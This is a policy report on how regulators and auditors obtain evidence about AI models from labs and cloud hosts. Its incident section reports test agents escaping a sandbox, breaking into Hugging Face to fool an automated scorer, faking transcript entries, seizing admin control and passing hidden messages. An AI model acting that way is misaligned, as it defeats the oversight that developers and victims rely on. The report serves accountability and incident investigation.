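An order under Articles 91 to 93 goes to the provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can all receive one about models they developed. But hosting Claude does not make Amazon answerable for it, and the fines for refusing access apply only to providers.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission demand information from a platform and from other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach. The AI Act's power to request information about general-purpose models does not extend to these other businesses.

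The difference matters when the lab does not have the evidence. Suppose the Commission wants to know whether Claude has been helping European users on Bedrock with cyberattacks. Anthropic can supply its own test results and give access to its own copy of the model, but it cannot hand over conversations that Amazon does not share with it. The Commission can ask Amazon for them, but Amazon could refuse, and European data protection law might give it reasons to do so.

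The Commission can seek training records by pressing the lab to get its bills and machine records from the host. If the lab fails to get them, it could say the host refused. That would be a fair defence if the host had the only copy and the lab had tried to get it, but a poor one if the lab had signed a contract that stopped it from asking. The Commission has not yet published a decision on such a defence.

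### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk before its release, in addition to the company's own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed an assessment, and for a company that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole, because a company that offers evaluators poor access may attract few applicants.

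After a model's release, signatories to the code should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free use of its most capable versions, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this through an API, at their own offices, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow agreed rules.

Three major hosts have accepted outside testing in principle, but only for their own models. The agreement Microsoft signed does not require it to admit an evaluator who wants to test an OpenAI model in Azure, and Amazon's does not give an evaluator of Claude any right to Bedrock's records.

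### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can satisfy these rules by disclosing that outsiders did very little.

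The law does not give anyone the right to inspect a model. It may still help an auditor later, because a developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a published document must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. The state can also fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for false statements.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring yearly outside audits of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. The law that California eventually passed has no such requirements for cluster operators, so a cloud host has duties under it only if it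 also develops frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law and adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but does not require outside audits.

### What each instrument covers

The table marks an instrument as reaching a host only if it applies to the company as a host. All the instruments except the FTC's orders can apply to Google or Microsoft as developers of their own models.

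| Instrument | Binding? | Reaches the lab? | Reaches the host? | Weights | Logs | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Voluntary to join; terms unpublished | If it signed | No announced duty | Use of the model, often with fewer safeguards | None announced | None announced |
| British memoranda | No, at least for Google DeepMind's | If it signed | No announced duty | "Technical access" in Google DeepMind's case | None announced | None announced |
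| June 2026 order and framework | No | If it takes part | No reported duty | Use of the model for up to 30 days | Reported logs of access during the review | None reported |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Yes | Yes, as provider | No, unless it has become the model's provider | Access to the model and source code; weights arguable | Those the provider has, if needed | Yes, from the provider |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | If it signed | No | Use of the model; publishing weights is one option | No general right | No general right |
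| California's law | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No; published safety reports only |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No; published safety reports only |
| FTC orders under Section 6(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documents about them | If the order asks for them | If the order asks for them |

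## Investigating an incident when the evidence is split between companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could hack. It believed the test machines were sealed off from the internet, but copies of both models, working as agents, got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during similar tests, the earliest in April.

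No single company had all the evidence in either case. OpenAI's August technical report describes the roles several companies played in the Hugging Face break-in. The third column below is partly inferred, because companies rarely publish a list of what they record.

| Party | Part in the incident | Records it probably had | Who used them publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the test | The agents' transcripts and messages, internal alerts | OpenAI and METR |
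| OpenAI's cloud host, unnamed | Ran some of the affected systems | Account, network and administrator activity | Not stated |
| Modal, a cloud computing company, and one of its customers | The agents took over the customer's application and worked from there | The agents' commands, activity on the platform | Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs |
| "Organization 1", a storage service | The agents kept files in a user's account | Files, uploads and logins | OpenAI preserved files from the account |
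| Hugging Face | Victim | Platform logs and security alerts | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's cloud hosts, unnamed | Ran some of its systems | Account, network and administrator activity | Not stated |

The best clue to OpenAI's cloud host comes from the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which the agents collect credentials from an Azure service for storing secrets, so at least part of the affected system probably ran on Microsoft's cloud. In its report, OpenAI refers only to its "public cloud environment" and does not mention asking the host for anything.

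### Detection

OpenAI had the first chance to notice. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents probing the research network during a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. Incident responders did not yet realise that the agents had been using the store to send each other messages. Axios highlighted these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) when the report appeared, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

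Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

The two companies connected their cases on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files while investigating a new alert on its own network, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The match depended on one company choosing to contact the other, because OpenAI had the stolen credentials and Hugging Face had the record of their theft.

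According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the following day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. If a lab does not search its test runs, or does not disclose what it finds, an intrusion like these may never become known.

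### Preservation

People repairing a system can easily destroy the evidence in it. OpenAI took the software store offline on 5 July and kept its storage. According to Willison's timeline, the company deleted the agents' messages at about the same time. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI saved a copy before clearing the live system. From 20 July it wiped compromised machines and began to rebuild a whole cluster. OpenAI does not say in its report whether it copied those machines first.

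A host can help because it can often copy a customer's disks before the customer rebuilds them, and because it keeps some records where the customer's administrators cannot alter them. These records matter more when the suspects are AI agents. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to the system that stored their messages. On 20 July OpenAI made the copy that METR later studied. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. It also found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments and easy to spot. The host's traffic records would have helped check both the messages and the transcripts.

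Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By then, any that kept logs for 90 days would have lost all logs from before 28 April. The organisation that Anthropic could not reach had no reason to stop deleting its logs.

### Obtaining the records

Hugging Face got some of its best evidence from a machine that belonged to neither company. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal while fighting off the intrusion. This was lucky, because a victim normally has no right to another company's logs and would have to ask Modal or Modal's customer for them, or persuade the police to request them. Hugging Face did report the break-in to law enforcement, which can usually get a court order for such records.

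OpenAI controlled what the outside investigators received. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in that set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller one, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received the agents' message archive and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

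OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR's two main sources both came from OpenAI, and its account lists no records from Modal, Organization 1 or a cloud host.

Another group of investigators, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies commonly arrange investigations this way, partly because it can let them keep the experts' work from opponents in court. The arrangement encourages frank advice, but it can also prevent regulators from seeing some of the best analysis.

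Anthropic needed help from Irregular, the testing company whose environment the models were using. The two had misunderstood each other about whether that environment had internet access. Anthropic had the transcripts, and Irregular presumably had at least some of the network logs. They reviewed the incidents together, and Irregular started its own investigation.

### Reconstruction

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July and matched them with its platform logs. From this evidence, it inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. But METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

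Hugging Face's logs showed clearly what the agents did to it but gave little indication of why. The reason matters when choosing a fix, because a company that thought the agents were only trying to get solutions might hide the answer sheets and leave the scorer unchanged.

In the transcripts, METR also counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

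Nobody could read all of this, so both investigations relied on AI. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI turned off the filters that had initially interfered with the work. But Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR also acknowledges that it might not have noticed if Sol had lied. An outside investigator would do better to use a second model from a different company, and needs to arrange access before an incident.

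### Publication

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days and published its long technical account in late July. OpenAI contributed to that account (Fortune, 2026), so it is not wholly independent of the lab. OpenAI and METR each published a report in late August.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty direct extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR says the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes a redaction.

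Unusually, METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that relies on companies to invite it in has a reason to soften its criticism.

OpenAI also did not name Organization 1 or its own cloud host, and Anthropic did not name its three victims. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and said it could not release more yet without exposing the organisations affected. It was also discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and could query the relevant models. Victims have a good claim to privacy, but that reason does not obviously apply to a cloud host. Outsiders can't ask the host what it recorded if they don't know which company it is.

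### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had sent both companies questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

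On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of these reports mentions a request to a cloud host, which is unsurprising because the Commission's powers apply to the company that provides the model.

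The labs' best defence may be that the AI Act does not cover what happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that legal experts made this point in October. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, so the labs could rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the attack.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. According to Bloomberg's sources, it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. It could also argue that some of the models were products. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Claude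 Opus 4.7 was responsible for the most serious of Anthropic's incidents. If a model was already on the European market when the test ran, the exemption for work before release fits poorly.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission would struggle to rely on this exclusion. The Act defines the phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The argument about released models seems stronger, but it would not cover the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

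### An earlier case: Microsoft's hosted email

A similar problem arose in 2023, when hackers linked to China attacked the host's own service. They obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024.

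The State Department discovered the break-in on 15 June 2023 because it paid for Microsoft's premium logs, which recorded when somebody opened a message. Microsoft could log this activity for every customer but sold it as an extra, so customers on cheaper plans had little chance of noticing the break-in themselves.

After criticism from officials and customers, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give customers on cheaper plans more of these logs at no extra charge. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The board recommended that all cloud providers include essential security logs in the basic service.

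Even Microsoft's own records had gaps, and the company never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it said that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash, but that because of its retention policies it no longer had logs that could prove the theft. It corrected that account in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, because it had found no such file containing the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

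The board did this without any power to compel evidence. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because refusing would have looked terrible for a major government supplier. A private lab with fewer government contracts might refuse. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was still investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. There is no public sign that the board was involved in the 2026 agent cases.

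### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now require labs to report serious incidents. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists such reporting among the EU duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Act sets no deadline in days for these companies, but the EU's code of practice does for those that sign it.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
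| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The provider documents the incident |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with such models | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The signatory keeps its incident documentation for at least five years |
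| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty on hosts |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No duty on hosts |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Cloud providers and other important businesses | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report about a month later | Cloud providers keep security logs for a period they set themselves |

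If the code's five-day limit applied to Anthropic's incidents, a first report was due by 29 July, the day before the company publicly disclosed them. Neither lab's published account mentions a report to the AI Office, although either may have filed one privately.

California's law does not clearly cover these cases. A loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their transcripts, but they did so to fool an automated scorer, so the company could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

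NIS2 is the only rule in the table that requires a host to keep records in its role as a host. The detailed rules for cloud providers require logs of network traffic and administrator activity, among other things, but the provider chooses how long to keep them. The provider also has to report an incident only if it is significant and affects the provider's own service. A company in Modal's position, whose platform remained secure while agents misused a customer's application, might have nothing to report.

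None of these rules requires a host to save a lab's records when someone else reports an incident. American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, but a host that only rented out the machines may not anticipate one or even know that an incident has happened.

### Proposals for an independent investigator

The usual model for an AI investigation body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for a similar "National Algorithms Safety Board". The NTSB can demand documents and testimony from an airline, an aircraft manufacturer or a maintenance firm. An AI equivalent could have required records from OpenAI, its cloud host, Modal and Organization 1 without an invitation from OpenAI.

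Labs could object that candour would expose them to lawsuits or prosecution, and this concern is serious. Schneier asked in August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. Blame is also hard to assign. According to The Record, Anthropic emphasised that its models had no goals of their own. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. An engineer at either company might hesitate to describe a mistake if a claimant could quote the interview.

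Aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and gather the underlying facts themselves. A similar rule for AI would keep investigators' conclusions out of such lawsuits without giving a lab immunity for what it did. It would not fully reassure people who feared criminal charges.

Confidentiality is a better argument against publishing everything an investigator sees than against having an investigator. Transcripts can reveal training methods, unpatched security flaws and victims' data. But OpenAI let METR's staff analyse more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises, mostly with the help of AI, and the NTSB listens to cockpit recordings that the law bars it from releasing. A public body could work the same way, as long as it, rather than the lab, decided what to remove from its report. Hosts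 would also worry about exposing other customers' activity, which their logs may include. Limiting an order to particular accounts and dates would address most of that concern.

A new body would also need scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days. If the labs continued to supply the computing power, the new body would depend on them for that as well.

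These costs make a full AI safety board hard to justify for minor incidents, but a small office with the power to order companies to preserve records would be cheap and could act within hours. It could send the order to every host and service that a lab or victim identified, and a court could settle disputes over access later. METR and others could keep doing much of the analysis. It would be better for Congress to create the office by statute than for a president to create it by executive order, as happened with the Cyber Safety Review Board, because a later administration could not abolish a statutory office on its own authority.

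## Conflicts of interest among hosts, labs, auditors and governments

An investigator who obtains a host's records still has to decide how far to trust the host. A cloud provider may own part of a lab, rent it computers, resell its models and compete with it at the same time. Auditors and governments have financial ties to the labs too.

### What a delayed model would cost Microsoft

Microsoft is the easiest host to study because it must disclose its dealings with OpenAI as a related party. An inspection could, for example, delay OpenAI's next model by 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

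Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, according to its annual report for the year to June (Microsoft, *Form 10-K*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) values the stake at about $135 billion, based on an older figure of 27%. At that value, a 5% fall in OpenAI's worth would cost Microsoft $6.75 billion on paper, more than OpenAI pays it in a typical quarter. A four-week delay would rarely lower OpenAI's value that much, but a finding that its best model was unsafe might, especially just before OpenAI raised money.

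Microsoft's reported profits are a poor guide to its financial interest in OpenAI. Its accounts record the change in what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, so they depend heavily on OpenAI's losses and fundraising. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June, mostly because of OpenAI's restructuring, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before. The net gain for July to September 2026 was only $207 million, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft (2026) also reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic for April to June, so it has money in both labs.

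As a supplier, Microsoft would lose less from a short delay. The $24.1 billion it took in from OpenAI last year was about 7% of its revenue. If OpenAI paid nothing for four weeks, Microsoft would lose about $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of a year's revenue. A delayed model would cost it far less, because OpenAI would keep serving its older models and training new ones. Microsoft is also short of computing capacity, so it could probably rent any idle chips to other customers.

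A supplier has more to fear from a customer that cannot pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months' worth of revenue, and accounts for a large part of Microsoft's $678 billion backlog of commercial orders. The investor newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that the backlog grew by 84% in a year, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The backlog a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, other customers' orders have since grown to about $461 billion, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI. If some of it did, OpenAI's share is now larger than that. An inspection that kept OpenAI's main product off the market for a year could put those orders at risk.

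The estimate that OpenAI supplies about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue is plausible but rough. 钛媒体's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* shows that it comes from comparing the year's $24.1 billion with the $37 billion annual rate Microsoft gave for its AI business as of March. That ratio is 65%, but the full-year share was probably higher because Microsoft's AI sales were smaller in the earlier months. Microsoft's cloud business as a whole depends much less on the labs, with nearly 90% of its revenue coming from customers other than frontier model companies, according to techstock01.

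The dependence may be growing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments for July to September at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. The site produced the article with AI assistance, so the figure needs checking against Microsoft's filing.

Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models through Azure and builds them into Copilot, which had more than 30 million paid seats by July. A delay to a new model would reduce those sales only if customers refused to use an older model or a competitor's, such as Claude, which Microsoft already sells. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's own revenue, but those payments are now capped, so a delay would only postpone the money if OpenAI was going to reach the cap anyway. Amazon could lose more from a delay to OpenAI Frontier, because it is the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute that product.

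Microsoft competes with OpenAI and could gain if OpenAI were delayed. It develops its own models, called MAI, and warns investors in its annual report that many of its AI partners compete with it. Microsoft said in July that its Maia 200 chips were running both OpenAI's models and MAI models. But the MAI products it highlighted in April created images and transcribed speech, so a delay to OpenAI's main model might not win Microsoft many customers.

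An auditor can't assume that Microsoft would always protect OpenAI. Microsoft probably would if a finding threatened OpenAI's value or ability to pay, because its stake in OpenAI and its backlog of OpenAI business are worth much more than anything its own AI group, MAI, is likely to gain. If the problem were smaller, Microsoft's staff might be glad to see a competitor's model delayed. Bills and machine records that Microsoft made before anyone planned an inspection are more reliable evidence than its opinion of the model.

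### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. The board is the best-known example of a host acting as a safety check on a lab, but Microsoft bypassed it at least once.

In late 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. That November, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that, according to colleagues, Microsoft had used GPT-4 in the test without the safety board's approval, and that the board had done nothing to stop a wider release after reports of strange behaviour.

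Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The two sides now agree on the central fact. Kokotajlo's claim that the board failed to act afterwards is second-hand and harder to check.

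OpenAI's directors seem to have learned about the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting to ask about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey reports that Altman also told the directors the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

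Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that the directors did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over product safety concerns. The review dealt with the directors' reasons, so it doesn't settle whether Microsoft or OpenAI broke their own rules in India.

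Microsoft had the skills to assess GPT-4 and a formal role in approving it, but it also wanted to put the model into Bing. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had to tell anyone else when Microsoft skipped the review. The test was small and took place early in the partnership, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft behaves now. But it does show that a host with a product to launch can bypass a check it helped create.

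The safety board was still useful because it kept records. Toner could compare Altman's statement with the list of approvals, and an outside auditor could also have compared the approvals with the dates Microsoft's servers began running each model. That second comparison would have exposed the Indian test without anyone having to report it. OpenAI's announcements of the October 2025 and April 2026 agreements don't mention the safety board, and it is unclear whether the board still reviews models.

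### Reasons for a host to be careful

There is still a reasonable case for relying on hosts. Microsoft earns about 93% of its revenue from sources other than OpenAI, including banks, hospitals and governments that could switch providers after a serious accident. It warns investors that misuse of its AI products could damage its reputation and attract regulators' attention. Customers could also sue Microsoft over harm caused by Copilot, whichever lab trained its model.

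Public embarrassment has made Microsoft act quickly. In February 2023, soon after the wider launch of Bing's chatbot, users published conversations in which it threatened people or declared its love for them. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because long conversations were confusing the model.

A host also has engineers who know how to run the model and can notice when it behaves oddly. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it can refuse to offer the model to its customers, and its contract may let it demand test results first. Microsoft had more of this power when OpenAI could not use another cloud provider. In June 2026, Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 over concerns about data retention, not the model's abilities, which showed some willingness to hold back a partner's product.

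These are good reasons to want a host to run its own safety tests, but weaker reasons to let those tests replace an outside audit, because a company that fears for its reputation also has a reason to keep quiet about an accident. Microsoft, for example, was slow to correct its account of the 2023 email theft. Microsoft also tells investors that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it allies with. If that is true of OpenAI, a regulator shouldn't count on Microsoft to make OpenAI fix a dangerous model.

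### Who pays and controls the auditors

Most AI auditors depend on the company they examine for money, computing power or permission to publish. METR takes no payment from labs, but it relies on free access to their models, and a small nonprofit would struggle to replace that access if a lab withdrew it.

| Auditor | Who pays | Who supplies the computing | Who can end the work | Who approves publication |
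|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, working with a lab | METR's donors | Mostly the lab, free of charge | The lab | Usually the lab |
| A firm hired under the White House accord | The lab | Not specified | Probably the lab | Not specified |
| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | Taxpayers | Not announced | Unclear from the published terms | Unclear; officials reportedly told it to pause reports |
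| Deloitte, Microsoft's financial auditor | Microsoft | Not relevant | Microsoft, which must then disclose the change | Securities law requires publication |

A lab can also punish an auditor by quietly not inviting it back. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in early 2023, then seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year. There is no evidence that its findings were the reason. The labs were growing fast and may have had other priorities, but an evaluator cannot tell why it wasn't invited back and may become more cautious in what it writes.

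Financial auditing has the same basic problem and has developed rules to limit it. Microsoft pays Deloitte, which has audited its accounts since 1983. American securities law requires Deloitte to be independent, so its audit staff may not, among other things, own Microsoft shares or design the accounting systems they check. Deloitte also gets to see the evidence. In its latest audit, it chose a sample of Microsoft's customer agreements and read the contracts.

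The annual report Microsoft must file also has a standard heading for changes in auditors and disagreements with them, so investors may notice if a company drops an auditor who raised an awkward question. A lab that dropped a safety evaluator would generally not have to tell anyone.

The White House accord has no comparable rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that it calls for independent assessments but does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks.

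Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. She also wants them to meet minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, be accredited. She acknowledges that Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assessments. Stricter rules could therefore bring it customers. Accreditation could also exclude small research groups that are good at testing models but less able to handle the paperwork. Her criticism of the accord is still sound, and a lab could meet most of her demands for disclosure without hiring a firm like hers.

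Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may help more than disclosure. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, they had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with surprise checks on some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

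The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying. It is also easier for a second inspector to re-measure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. But AI labs could copy the basic arrangement by paying into a common fund, which a neutral body would use to hire auditors and buy computing. The auditors would still need the lab's cooperation, but they would not need its money or free credits.

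### The abandoned plan for labs to test each other

Labs can also turn to competitors for skilled testers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models and published the results. In 2026 they came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would have been legally binding. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, says each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, says the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

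One of the two explanations Ehsan suggests is secrecy, since tests could reveal a model's weaknesses to a competitor, which might also train a cheaper model on the tested model's answers. This explanation is not very convincing for the reported terms, because the competitor would have been testing models that any customer could use. It would be much stronger for a deal that included unreleased models or access to models' internal workings.

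The other explanation is legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a danger and OpenAI kept selling the model, an injured customer could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". He presumably saw this as an advantage because it would pressure labs to act on warnings, but a lab's lawyers could see it as a reason not to sign. Ehsan argues that a rule that applied to every lab would remove the disadvantage of going first.

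Even if the deal had gone ahead, it would have been a limited substitute for an independent audit. It covered only released models, so no test would have come before a launch. Each lab might also have exaggerated its competitor's faults to gain customers, or understated them in the hope of similar treatment. Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, both praised cross-testing, but neither is neutral. Musk's company rents computers to Anthropic and competes with both labs, while Suleyman's employer owns shares in both.

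The companies continued to cooperate after the deal failed. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

### Governments as customers

Labs do not pay the salaries of government evaluators, but other parts of the government may depend on the labs' products. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for $1. All four labs have testing agreements with CAISI, a federal evaluator.

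The American government also relies on the hosts. The Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. If an evaluator found a serious fault in a model that ran on one of these clouds, other officials might have to stop using a system they needed, which would give them a reason to question the finding or ask to keep it secret.

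Britain combined the two roles in its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover both the use of AI in public services and safety research. The technology secretary, who signed for the government, was also responsible for the AI Security Institute. A minister who has just announced a partnership would have a reason not to publish evidence that the partner's model was unsafe, though that doesn't mean ministers influence the institute's test results.

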